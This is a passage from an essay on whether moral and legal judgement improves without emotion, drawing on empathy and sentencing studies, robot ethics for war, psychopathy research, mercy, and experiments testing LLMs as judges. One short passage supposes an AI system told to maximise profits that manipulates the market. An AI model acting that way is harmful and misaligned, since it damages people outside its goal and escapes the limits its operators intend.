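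Even this correction can leave people out. Ben-Moshe notes that a spectator formed in a slave-owning society might take "other people" to mean other slaveholders, and so be fair to everyone except the slaves. Removing the spectator's emotions would not help, because the mistake is about whose interests count. The hospital software that predicted patients' costs had no feelings, yet it directed help away from black patients who were as sick as white ones. An impartial judge must have no favourites and leave nobody out, and a judge without emotions can fail at both.

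### One girl or three million children

Sympathy for a suffering stranger may send help to the wrong place, just as favouring a friend can, though it is less obviously a bias. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid people at a university in Pennsylvania five dollars to fill in a survey about technology, then gave each person a letter inviting them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. Some letters contained statistics, such as that food shortages in Malawi were affecting more than three million children. Others had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who faced severe hunger.

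In the first experiment, half of the 121 participants also read a short lesson beforehand, explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. In a later experiment with 159 people, some letters contained both Rokia's story and the statistics. The average donations were:

| | Statistics | Rokia | Rokia and statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no lesson | $1.17 | $2.83 | – |
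| First experiment, after the lesson | $1.26 | $1.36 | – |
| Later experiment | $1.14 | $2.38 | $1.43 |

The lesson made people more consistent, but only because they gave Rokia less, and they gave hardly any more to the millions. In another experiment, people who had just done arithmetic problems gave Rokia less than people who had just described their feelings about words like "baby". Which task they had done made no difference to how much they gave to statistical victims.

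Small and colleagues describe the bias as valuing similar lives differently. There is no correct amount to give to a stranger, so nobody can show that $2.83 is too much or $1.17 too little. People could correct the bias by caring more about the millions or less about Rokia until they value both equally, and in these experiments deliberation made them care less about Rokia. Charities may therefore be right to use a poster child, since people might give less without one, even though the money might do more good elsewhere.

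The experiments are weaker evidence about emotion than they appear. In the first one, people who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics, although feelings and donations were more closely related among those who saw her without the lesson than in the other groups. The effect itself is also in doubt. *Sympathy and callousness*, a page in FORRT's atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the work, in which Maier and colleagues (2024) found no support for a difference between identifiable and statistical victims. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, a series of studies from the same year, found that identifying a victim made people more emotional but mostly did not make them willing to donate more. Sympathy may well be biased towards the child in the photograph but influence what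 people do less than psychologists once thought.

### Bloom against empathy

The psychologist Paul Bloom thinks the bias is serious enough that people should stop using empathy as a moral guide. By empathy he means feeling what another person feels, not just understanding it. In *Against Empathy* (Carnegie Council, 2016), the transcript of a talk, he compares it to a spotlight that lights up one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. He argues that if a vaccine killed one little girl, the public would probably demand an end to the programme even if it was saving many other children, because people can empathise with the girl's parents but not with a statistic about lives saved.

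Bloom also describes an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Batson about Sheri Summers, a dying girl waiting for a treatment that would ease her pain. Other children are ahead of her because they have waited longer or need it more. Most people say they would not move her to the top of the list. When the experimenter first asks them to imagine how she feels, they are more willing to move her up, even though this puts her ahead of a child they have heard nothing about.

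This case is similar to the decision about the last ventilator, and here empathy does seem to make the decision worse. But the problem comes from imagining only one child's pain. Someone who imagined the pain of every child on the list would have no special reason to favour Sheri, which is why Firth made his observer able to imagine everything at once. People can't do that, but they can keep to the list, as most of Batson's participants did until he told them how to think about Sheri.

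Bloom wants people to keep some emotion in their moral judgements, since he agrees with Hume that reason alone does not move them to act. He recommends compassion, which he defines as "a more distanced love and kindness and concern for others" (quoted in *The dark side of empathy*, Yale Alumni Magazine). A doctor can want a frightened patient to get better without becoming frightened too, and Bloom thinks such a doctor is more useful and less likely to burn out. Some of his critics doubted that people can have compassion without empathy. In his final response to them in the Boston Review, Bloom said it was almost surely a mistake to think the two come as "a package".

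Love and kindness are emotions, so Bloom's argument favours replacing one emotion with another. A defender of emotionless judgement might answer that compassion matters because of the concern it involves, and that this concern need not be felt. Elizabeth Stoker Bruenig, replying to Bloom, mentions a Buddhist form of compassion that is a detached commitment to a principle, and compares it to Kant's ethics. A machine could presumably follow a principle of giving everyone's good equal weight, which would avoid empathy's spotlight on particular people. But the principle would have to come from someone who cared about people, and Bloom's evidence concerns people who already care about others.

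### Problems without precedent

Greene offers a more general reason to distrust emotion. In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014), he restates his dual-process theory by comparing moral thinking to a camera. Emotional responses are the automatic settings, which are quick and work well for ordinary shots, while deliberate reasoning is the manual mode, which is slow but can handle unusual ones.

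Greene argues that automatic responses must be shaped by evolution, culture or a person's own trial and error. If none of these has involved enough experience with a certain kind of problem, good automatic responses to it would be a "cognitive miracle". People should therefore rely more on reasoning for unfamiliar moral problems, which include many that come from new technology or from contact between cultures.

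An experiment that Greene and colleagues published in 2009 shows how automatic responses might mislead. When the only way to stop the trolley was to push the man off the footbridge by hand, 31% of participants approved. When he could be dropped through a trapdoor with a distant switch instead, 63% approved. The man dies either way, and it is hard to see why a switch should make killing him more acceptable. Humans have had little opportunity to evolve an aversion to killing by remote control, so a weak reaction to it may reflect inexperience.

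The philosopher Selim Berker had already objected to Greene's earlier work in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009). Berker considers the best version of the argument to be roughly this:

1. The emotional responses that make people refuse to push are responses to how personal the harm is.
2. How personal a harm is makes no moral difference.
3. So these responses give us no reason to think that pushing is wrong.

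Brain scans might help to establish the first line, but they could not establish the second, which is a moral claim. If we accept that claim and know that people's verdicts depend on how personal the harm is, we can distrust those verdicts whichever part of the brain produces them. Berker adds that people who simply count deaths may be ignoring something that matters. A critic of emotion would also need a moral argument to rule that out.

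Greene accepts that a moral premise is needed, but replies that it can be one nobody disputes, such as that a defendant's race should not affect the verdict. Berker is right about the neuroscience, but Greene can still use the trapdoor experiment, which needs no scanner, against people who agree that distance is irrelevant. They would have to change one of their verdicts, but the experiment doesn't settle whether they should become more willing to push or less willing to use the trapdoor.

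Greene's point about unfamiliar problems is also harder to apply than it looks. Pushing someone to his death is among the oldest ways of killing, so evolution and culture have had plenty of time to shape our response to it. The certainty that the push will save five people is the unfamiliar part of the footbridge case. Someone could therefore use Greene's point to defend our aversion to pushing and distrust the certainty.

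Manual mode also involves emotion. In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008), Greene suggested that weighing lives against each other probably has an emotional element, which works like a currency that people can add up, while the aversion to pushing someone works like an alarm. His advice would then be to ignore some of the alarms but still use the currency. Machines can be limited by their experience too, since a program that learned from old decisions could be as badly prepared for a new kind of case as any human instinct.

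### Parole boards and football

Evidence that moods affect sentences would be a simpler argument for emotionless judges, because nobody claims that a bad mood gives a judge moral insight. The most famous study, *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), analysed 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on prisoners' requests for parole. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session, nearly none by the end, and about 65% again after a break for food.

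The researchers did not measure hunger or mood, although people often cite their study as proof that hungry judges are harsh. The cases also did not come up in random order. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, found that the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. Those prisoners succeeded about 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners who had one. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they took lawyers into account.

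In *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (2016), Andreas Glöckner also pointed out that favourable rulings took longer than refusals, about seven minutes on average compared with five. A judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will therefore leave mostly refusals for the end of the session. Glöckner's simulations showed that this alone could produce much of the drop. A fall to almost zero was suspicious anyway, because it would mean that hunger mattered more than anything the prisoner had done. Some effect of tiredness may remain, but the study cannot show how large it is.

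*Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles* (Eren and Mocan, 2018) provides better evidence. It compares juvenile court sentences in Louisiana from 1996 to 2012 with the results of Louisiana State University's football team. When the team lost a game it was expected to win, judges gave sentences about a month longer on average during the following week. Expected losses and surprise wins had no such effect. The effect came from judges who had taken their first degree at the university, which makes it hard to explain by anything other than disappointment. But a strong team seldom loses unexpectedly, so the estimate depends on fairly few weeks.

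The judges' disappointment over their team was an incidental emotion, like the disgust that hardly mattered in the experiments. A judge who has followed a team since college may feel more strongly and for longer than a student who has smelled a fart spray. Black defendants received most of the extra time, so the disappointment may have acted on an existing prejudice, which a judge in a good mood would still have.

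Sentencing would only improve if football results stopped affecting it, because the score of a game contains no information about the defendant. This doesn't mean a judge should feel nothing about the crime, since evidence about the case can correct anger at an assault but not disappointment about a game.

### Soldiers and robots

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do, partly because they would not act on emotion. A soldier who is unsure whether an approaching figure is armed may shoot out of fear. A robot does not need to protect itself in the same way, so it could wait to find out. It also would not take revenge for a dead comrade.

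Arkin compares robots with soldiers as they actually behave. He cites a US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq, in which about 10% reported mistreating civilians by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to do so as those with low levels. He also argues that stress makes people fit new information to what they already expect. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people.

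In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch replied that emotion also restrains killing. It imagined a frightened mother running after her two children, who were playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier could identify with her fear and see that the family was harmless, whereas a robot might detect only two armed people and a third running towards it. Human Rights Watch also warned that a dictator could use robots against his own people without worrying that they would refuse to fire.

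The mother's case is partly about recognition. A robot that had learned to tell toy guns from real ones and a worried parent from an attacker would not need to share her fear to hold its fire, and engineers could test whether it recognised the difference. The point about the dictator is harder to answer, because a robot that identified every protester correctly would be just as useful to him. Some human soldiers protect protesters by refusing orders to shoot people they feel for.

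That protection is unreliable. Bloom describes a study in which male football fans felt less empathy for a man receiving electric shocks if he supported the rival team, and soldiers have stronger reasons than football fans to see the other side as enemies. In one of Bloom's own experiments, participants read about an imaginary atrocity against journalists, and the more empathy they felt, the more they favoured military retaliation. Compassion for victims on one's own side can therefore lead to more killing. Arkin considers how soldiers often behave, while Human Rights Watch considers how they behave at their best. A fair comparison would need to count both the civilians whom frightened or vengeful soldiers kill and those whom compassionate soldiers spare, but nobody records the second group.

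Arkin evidently wanted his robots to lack fear and anger but to keep some of the effects of guilt. He and a colleague designed a component that works somewhat like guilt. When an attack does more damage to civilians than the robot had predicted, a number in its program goes up, and the higher the number, the more of its weapons the robot loses the use of. This is a functional emotion, an internal state that affects the robot's behaviour much as an emotion would, whether or not it feels anything.

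### Which emotions to remove

The case for removing emotion from moral judgement is strongest for moods unrelated to the decision, and for panic and revenge in war. A judge's mood after a football match should not affect a defendant's sentence. Soldiers have reason to fear for their lives, but a robot can be replaced, so its designers have little reason to imitate that fear. Soldiers' anger at an enemy may be justified, but not when they take it out on villagers who had no part in the attack.

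The other arguments support correcting emotion but not removing it. An impartial judge needs feelings that do not depend on who the parties are, and sympathy that is too narrow could be widened. If Greene is right, people should check their emotional reactions against reasons when a problem is new, but those reasons still have to start from something they care about.

It is difficult to remove only some emotions in humans. The patients with ventromedial damage lost much of their empathy and guilt but kept their anger, which is nearly the reverse of what a court or an army would want. Engineers may have more freedom to choose a machine's emotional responses, but someone would still have to make the moral decision about which responses it should have, to whom and how strongly.

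## What would a judge without emotion lack?

Engineers who can choose a machine's emotional responses could also give it none. Such a judge would never pass a longer sentence because of a football loss, but it might lack something that good judges need. Philosophers have claimed that it would not understand what matters to people, would not care enough to act on what it did understand, could not show mercy, and could not regret the harm that even a right decision does.

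Some of these losses would make the rulings worse, while others would affect only the judge. We can tell them apart by imagining two judges, one with ordinary emotions and one with none, who give the same ruling in every case for thirty years. If something is still wrong with the emotionless judge, it must be something other than the rulings.

### Knowing what pain is

In *The danger of ethics without empathy*, the philosopher Heidi Maibom says she uses empathy as a moral guide. When she empathises with caged animals, for example, she begins to think caging them is wrong. She thinks the dispute about empathy comes down to whether people can truly understand what matters to others, and what damages their wellbeing, without empathising with them.

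Emotion might help a judge notice things. Someone upset by a bruise on a child's arm will look again and ask how it got there. But sympathy for one child can also make people forget the others, and engineers can train a program to look for bruises. Emotion is more useful for noticing something that nobody thought to train the program to look for.

Carissa Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, makes a stronger claim. In philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity and betray its friends as people do, without ever feeling pleasure, pain or guilt. Véliz thinks that algorithms already resemble moral zombies in some of what they do, and that neither can be a moral agent. Her argument is roughly this:

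1. To act for a moral reason, an agent has to understand what it means to hurt or benefit someone.
2. Only a being that has felt pain and pleasure can understand this.
3. Algorithms feel nothing.
4. So algorithms cannot act for moral reasons.

If a woman asks a moral zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, the zombie will step off. Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason, since it doesn't know what pain is. But people have what Véliz calls an "internal moral lab". They imagine what an action would do to someone, remember what pain is like, and flinch.

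Moor's point that an outsider can be competent once informed is an obvious reply to the second line of argument. Most judges have never been to prison and rely on other people's testimony about it. Véliz accepts that someone who has never given birth can empathise with a woman in labour, because some experience of pain is enough. A magistrate can learn from a former prisoner's account because she knows what it is like to be bored, to be afraid and to miss her children. A machine that had never felt anything would have no such experience to draw on.

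People who are born unable to feel physical pain offer a partial test. In 2006, the pain researcher Nicolas Danziger and his colleagues compared twelve of them with healthy volunteers. Both groups gave similar ratings to the pain in written descriptions of injuries and in photographs of faces. But when they watched clips of accidents without seeing or hearing how the victims reacted, the twelve gave lower ratings than the volunteers. They seem to have learned from other people most of what they needed to judge pain, and to have underestimated it when nobody showed it. However, they had presumably all known fear and grief, unlike a machine that has never suffered.

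A machine that had only people's testimony could still learn which injuries they beg doctors to treat first and how much they would give up to avoid a year in prison. That may be enough to rank harms by severity, and much of sentencing consists of ranking harms. According to Nerantzi (2025), in *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, Maibom herself argued in 2008 that there are paths to "deep moral understanding" other than empathy.

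Véliz grants that an algorithm might get moral questions right most of the time, but she expects it to fail in unfamiliar cases because it would be following a stand-in for what matters. A programmer who wants a robot not to make people suffer might tell it not to make them cry, and the robot would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer can add an exception for vaccines, but there will always be another case that nobody foresaw. This is a good objection to programs that follow a list of instructions. It applies less clearly to an LLM, which has been trained on many accounts of children crying at the doctor's and could probably explain why the doctor should vaccinate them anyway.

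Véliz's main conclusion would stand even if the machine never made a mistake. She would say that only one of the two judges with identical records ever acted for a moral reason. That claim is about the judge's reasons rather than the sentence, and a defendant who wants a fair sentence might not mind a judge who lacks moral reasons.

### Elliot

Understanding what matters is of little use to a judge who cannot decide. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient he called Elliot, a businessman who had lost part of his frontal lobes to a brain tumour and the operation to remove it. Elliot's intelligence and memory remained normal. Given an awkward social situation, he could think of several responses and predict the consequences of each. He also did well on a standard test of moral reasoning.

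But Elliot described his many misfortunes as calmly as if they had happened to someone else. He could spend a whole afternoon at work deciding whether to sort documents by date or by size. He lost his job, went bankrupt after a bad investment, and divorced twice. After listing the possible responses to one of the test situations, he remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do. Damasio came to think that Elliot's cold reasoning kept him from giving different options different values and, in a passage Nerantzi quotes, "made his decision-making landscape hopelessly flat".

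The argument for extending Elliot's case to machines is that any real decision involves more considerations than anyone has time to examine. Feelings immediately mark some options as bad, so a person need not think them through. Without feelings, a judge might deliberate forever or choose more or less at random. Zargar lists this argument among those claiming that emotion would improve a machine's moral capacity.

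Elliot's case suggests that people need emotion to decide well, although a single patient with a large injury may have had other problems too, such as poor impulse control. It does not show that machines need emotion. Samuel's checkers program could rank its options by their scores, which Elliot failed to do, and nobody supposes that it felt anything about them. A decider needs some way to value options and some rule for when to stop. The difficulty is that somebody has to choose the machine's scores. In checkers, the scores only have to help the program win, but parents fighting over custody of a child have no agreed test of a good outcome.

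Elliot's case is also a reason for caution about testing a machine's moral competence with written questions. He answered well on paper, but his answers didn't predict how he would manage his own life.

### What psychopaths know

Like the patients with ventromedial damage, Elliot had normal emotions until he was an adult. Psychopaths lack guilt and empathy from an early age. They are not delusional, and their reasoning is usually sound. Jack Henry Abbott, a diagnosed psychopath whom Nerantzi quotes, wrote from prison that there were emotions "that I know only through words, reading, and in my immature imagination". If people like him could not learn what is wrong, that would be evidence that a machine without emotion could not learn it either.

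Psychologists have tested this by asking people about two kinds of rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, most children can tell moral rules from conventional ones by age four. They say it would be fine to wear pyjamas to school if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting another child would be wrong whatever the teacher said. In 1995, the psychologist James Blair gave a version of this test to psychopathic offenders and other offenders, all of whom faced charges of murder or manslaughter. The psychopaths did not distinguish between the two kinds of rule, while the other offenders answered much as ordinary adults do.

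*Psychopaths and blame* reports that psychopaths tended to call every transgression unacceptable no matter who allowed it, so they treated talking in class like hitting. This is the opposite of the mistake the philosopher Neil Levy attributed to them when he concluded that, for a psychopath, hurting someone is no worse than double-parking. One possible explanation is that they were prisoners who hoped for release and wanted to sound strict. Their reasons were more revealing than their verdicts, because when researchers asked why it is wrong to hit a child, some psychopaths replied that it was not socially acceptable, according to Nerantzi.

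In 2012, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues repeated the test in a way that kept prisoners from scoring better by trying to sound strict. They told 109 prisoners, who varied in how psychopathic they were, that half of the acts on a list would be wrong even if no rule or law forbade them, and asked them to identify those acts. The prisoners' overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, but intelligence and some individual psychopathic traits did. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

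A prisoner might pass this test by knowing what other people think. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that tried to separate this knowledge from personal judgement by asking some participants what they found acceptable and others what society would accept. People with more psychopathic traits seemed to differ from the rest on both questions. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* found that psychopathic traits affected judgements about causing emotional distress, although several earlier studies using standard dilemmas had found no impairment in judgements about harming victims. Researchers also disagree about whether the test with pyjamas and hitting identifies moral judgements at all.

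On this evidence, people with very little guilt or empathy can learn most of what others consider wrong, perhaps with gaps where they would need to appreciate somebody's distress. Psychopaths mostly seem to lack a reason to care whether something is wrong. These findings are moderately good news for machine judges, because they suggest that a judge can learn most moral rules with very little emotion.

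### Psychopathic robots

In 2010, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argued that robots which followed moral rules without emotion would be "psychopathic" and therefore dangerous. He did not expect robots to have real emotions, since they have no consciousness, but he proposed that engineers might one day build robots that learn to appear to have them. He pointed out that human morality already relies on appearances, because people cannot look into each other's minds either.

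The comparison between emotionless machines and psychopaths leaves out psychopaths' desires, which are part of what makes them dangerous. A violent psychopath wants money, excitement or control over other people, and has no guilt or compassion to hold him back. A robot without emotions would also lack that restraint, but it would pursue only what its goal required. Nerantzi therefore compares AI systems with a calmer kind of psychopath, who plans carefully and often does well in finance. An AI system told to maximise profits might manipulate the market, because nothing in its goal rules that out. She is right about the danger, but much of it comes from the goal. If someone could write a goal that took proper account of everyone affected, a program with that goal would be much less like a psychopath.

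A machine that does not care also cannot object when people give it a bad goal. Véliz describes software that finds customers for expensive, low-quality colleges in the United States by looking for people in poor areas who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. The software does not consider whether this is right, and it cannot resign. Plenty of people do similar work for years, but some resign, and their employers have to worry about that.

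Coeckelbergh's remedy might make things worse. Zargar notes that a machine that expresses emotions it lacks could manipulate people's feelings much as psychopaths do.

An earlier argument by the philosopher Jeanette Kennett answers his charge differently. In *Autism, empathy and moral agency*, Kennett (2002) starts from the common view that psychopaths are amoral because they lack empathy. Researchers had said that autistic people lack empathy too, but autistic people are not amoral, so lack of empathy cannot be the explanation. According to Bollard (2013), in *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency*, Kennett thought that the difference lay in a "reverence for reason", which autistic people have and psychopaths do not. Someone who finds other people's feelings hard to read can still ask what she owes them and try to treat like cases alike. Kennett took this as support for Kant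 against Hume.

Bollard objects that the two groups differ in their feelings as well. Psychopaths are good at working out what others feel but are not moved by it, while autistic people often have trouble working it out but respond when they know. In one experiment, parents playing with their children pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer. Autistic children were less likely to notice, but those who did were as upset as other children and as likely to offer comfort. The blog Critical Neurodiversity (2020) goes further and calls the evidence that autistic people lack empathy shaky and prejudiced.

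If Bollard is right, autism is not an example of morality without emotion. Kennett may still be right that concern for reasons can largely make up for missed social cues, but that concern is itself a form of caring. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Autism and Sociopathy*, a set of lecture notes, raises the possibility that nobody could tell moral rules from mere conventions without feeling moved by morality. A machine might apply reasons consistently without any such feeling, and the consistency matters more to someone waiting for a ruling.

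### Equity and mercy

Consistency is a virtue in a judge only up to a point. Aristotle observed in *Nicomachean Ethics* that laws have to be general, but no general statement is right about every case. When a law fails for this reason, a judge should correct it by ruling as the lawmakers would have if they had known about the case. Aristotle called this *equity* and compared it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the stone.

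Suppose a law gives at least five years in prison to anyone who carries more than 500 grams of cocaine. The police stop Dana, who is 22, with 600 grams in her bag. The man she lives with told her to deliver it, and he broke her wrist the last time she refused. She earned nothing from it. He was not with her when the police stopped her, so the court decides the threat was not immediate enough for a defence of duress and gives her the five-year minimum.

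The lawmakers used weight because people who carry a lot of cocaine are usually important in the trade. Dana is not, so equity favours a shorter sentence. To see this, a judge needs to know the law's purpose and the facts of the case, but may not need to feel anything for Dana. A program given the lawmakers' reason for using weight could detect that weight was misleading here. If it failed to, its ruling would be worse, and people could point out the mistake.

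In *Equity and Mercy* (1993), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues for mercy, which goes beyond correcting the law. In a different version of Dana's case, nobody threatened her and she took a share of the profits, so she is exactly the kind of person the lawmakers had in mind. But she grew up in a flat where her mother sold drugs, was packing them herself at ten and left school at fourteen. Every adult who ever looked after her was in the trade.

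Nussbaum draws on the Roman philosopher Seneca, who defined mercy as a leaning towards leniency in punishment. A merciful judge imagines Dana's life from the inside, as a reader does with a character in a novel, and sees how much kept Dana from a better life. She may also wonder whether she would have done any better herself. She might then give Dana three years, while still thinking that Dana is guilty and that what she did was wrong.

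If mercy requires this kind of imagination, and the imagination requires emotion, a judge without emotion cannot be merciful, though it could still be lenient. A court could instruct a program to take six months off a sentence if the defendant had a parent in the drug trade, and four if the defendant left school early. But such a list is another general rule, and the next defendant's misfortune may not be on it. A better program might read the whole story and also arrive at three years. Nobody would have relented towards Dana, but she would spend the same time in prison, so whether she is owed a judge who could relent is a question about respect.

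Mercy can also be arbitrary. Suppose Kim has the same history as Dana and committed the same crime. Dana cries in court, speaks well and reminds the judge of her niece. Kim stares at the floor and gives one-word answers, which may be a habit she learned in childhood. The judge could easily give Dana three years and Kim five. People who have had the worst lives may be the hardest to like and so get the least mercy.

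One defence is that nobody has a right to mercy, so Kim has no complaint if Dana receives it. This works for a private lender who forgives one debt and not another, but a court acts for the public and should not grant years of freedom on the basis of charm. It would be better, as Nussbaum's approach suggests, for the judge to follow Kim's story as closely as Dana's, though this takes time and often a good lawyer.

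An emotionless judge who gave both women five years would treat them equally, but Dana would be worse off and Kim no better off. If their childhoods justify a three-year sentence, Kim should get three years too. The objection therefore applies to how judges distribute mercy, and it applies to mercy itself only if judges cannot learn to distribute it better.

### Being sorry

Dana's judge can change the sentence because of what she feels, but other feelings come too late to change anything. In *Moral Luck*, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel worse about it than any bystander because he did it. Williams called this feeling *agent-regret*. The driver's friends will rightly tell him that he is not to blame, but they would think there was something odd about him if he agreed immediately and drove on.

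Williams also argued that when two obligations conflict, the one a person rightly sets aside does not disappear. Someone who misses a friend's wedding to take an injured stranger to hospital has done the right thing, but still owes the friend an apology. Philosophers call what is left over a *moral remainder*. Suppose a doctor has promised the only free ventilator to one patient, and a second patient arrives who has a far better chance of surviving. Even if she is right to give it to the second, the first will die because she broke her promise, and it would be natural for her to feel guilty.

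A person can wrong somebody without having had a better option, so the doctor can appropriately feel guilt even though she did not act wrongly. A critic can say that she should feel only regret, because guilt involves believing that one has acted wrongly. But the first patient had a claim on her because of her promise, and the second patient's better chances outweighed that claim without cancelling it. By feeling guilty, she recognizes this. If she had promised nothing and chosen between two strangers, agent-regret would better describe what she ought to feel, since neither patient would have had a special claim on her.

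A machine could do some of what guilty people do. It could keep a record of every claim it had overridden, much as Arkin's robot keeps count of unexpected harm to civilians, and the hospital could use the record to decide whether to buy another ventilator. It could also make sure the family received an explanation and some money. But it could not be sorry, and if the hospital's director apologised, she would be apologising for a choice she did not make. In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Robert Sparrow (2021) argues that a moral dilemma is a problem for the particular person who faces it, and if a machine chooses, there may be no such person. Punishing the machine would not help either. Véliz says that locking up a robot would be mere show, because losing freedom is a punishment only for a being that values it.

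This loss concerns only the one who decides, because the ruling was right. It is a real loss to a family who want somebody to be sorry, but it is hard to believe it should outweigh many lives. If a machine's choices saved noticeably more patients than a doctor's, few people would let those patients die so that a doctor could feel remorse about the others. Remorse is also hard on doctors. Sparing them some of it might even be a reason to use the machine, as long as somebody is still troubled enough by the deaths to ask why the hospital had only one ventilator.

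## Do today's AI systems judge without emotion?

LLMs could pick up the ways emotion affects human judgement without having any emotions themselves, because they learn from text that people wrote, including love letters, insults and speeches to juries. This gives some reason to doubt that a machine which feels nothing will also judge coldly, as people on both sides of the argument about emotionless judges tend to assume. Nobody knows how to test whether an LLM feels anything, but researchers can test whether its decisions change when emotion comes into a case, and several groups have done so since 2025.

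### A war-crimes appeal

In 2016, Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn published an experiment in which 31 US federal judges decided a simulated appeal in a war-crimes case. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave the same appeal to OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. The model received the facts, the relevant law and summaries of earlier decisions, and had to decide whether to uphold the lower court's ruling.

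The experiment varied whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically and whether the lower court had followed or departed from precedent, meaning earlier rulings on the same legal question. With the four resulting versions of the case, researchers can separate the effect of sympathy from the effect of precedent.

Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the federal judges showed the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran tried rewording their instructions to make the model decide more like the judges, but this did not work. They call GPT-4o a *formalist*, a judge who applies the law as written and disregards everything else.

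Law students in the original experiment decided much as GPT-4o did, though they presumably had ordinary feelings about war criminals. They had probably learned that sympathy is not supposed to count in an appeal. GPT-4o's decisions therefore look like what people expected from a machine without emotions, but a person who has emotions can produce the same pattern.

GPT-4o's formalism may come from its training data. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports a lecture in which Posner said that AI learns the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in published opinions. Judges who feel sorry for a defendant seldom give that as the reason for a ruling, so a model trained on their opinions could apply the law formalistically even if it responded to emotion in other contexts.

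The evidence about the judges is also limited. The experiment divided 31 judges among four versions of the case, only about eight per version, so it could have missed a moderate effect of precedent on their decisions.

### A car accident in another state

In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran repeated the exercise with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, using an experiment originally done with 61 federal judges. As *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* describes, the judge had to decide which state's law applied to an imaginary car accident. Half of the task used Wyoming's *rule*, which applies the law of the state where the accident happened and leaves no room for judgement. The other half used South Dakota's looser *standard*, which applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. The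 researchers took this to be the state where both parties lived. They also varied where the accident happened and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic.

Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* gives the results for GPT-5, the judges and several other models:

| Decider | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
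| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

Only two states' laws could apply, so choosing between them at random would have followed the law about half the time. GPT-4.1 did no better. Being a machine therefore does not guarantee that a model follows rules strictly. Google's and OpenAI's later models did, unlike some of their predecessors.

Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic party, so something other than sympathy must explain the judges' 52%. This finding may differ from the earlier result because a dispute about a car accident stirs less feeling than a war crime, or because the earlier study had so few judges.

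### Mistakes or discretion?

The judges may have made mistakes, or they may have seen that the law would give a bad result and avoided it. The Washington Post, in a passage reprinted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, described the first experiment as evidence of either the judges' fallibility or "their superior wisdom". Posner and Saran lean towards wisdom, arguing that the apparent weakness of human judges is a strength because people can depart from a rule that would lead to a bad decision. In his lecture, Posner pointed out that law students apply the law as rigidly as AI does, and asked whether anyone would want them as judges.

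The car accident experiment partly tests whether judges who depart from the law are using discretion or making mistakes. Under South Dakota's standard, a judge who picks the other state may be using discretion that the law allows, but Wyoming's rule allows none. If the judges were using discretion, they should have departed from the law mostly under the standard. They did depart from it more often there, but the difference was not statistically significant, and they also departed from the plain rule. With only 61 judges divided between the two states, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Still, at least some of the departures look like mistakes, and Posner said that the judges occasionally got the facts or the law wrong.

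The judges are harder to defend in the war-crimes case. Spamann and Klöhn varied how likeable the defendant was, which has no bearing on whether the lower court had applied the law correctly, so the judges' defenders cannot appeal to equity. A judge influenced by likeability is more like the one who gave Dana a shorter sentence than Kim because Dana cried in court.

None of this shows that GPT-5 would make a good judge. Neither experiment tested whether the models would notice a case in which applying the rule would be plainly absurd. A judge who always follows the rule will get a perfect score on any test where following the rule counts as the right answer.

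Models are also less steady when the law depends on the ordinary meaning of a word. Posner's lecture mentions a federal appeals judge who asked an AI model whether putting a trampoline in the ground counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Purushothama, Waldon and Schneider (2025), in *Not ready for the bench*, tested models on legal interpretation and found that they often disagreed with ordinary speakers and could reach a different conclusion when the same question was asked differently, which a formalist should not do.

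### Adding one emotional word

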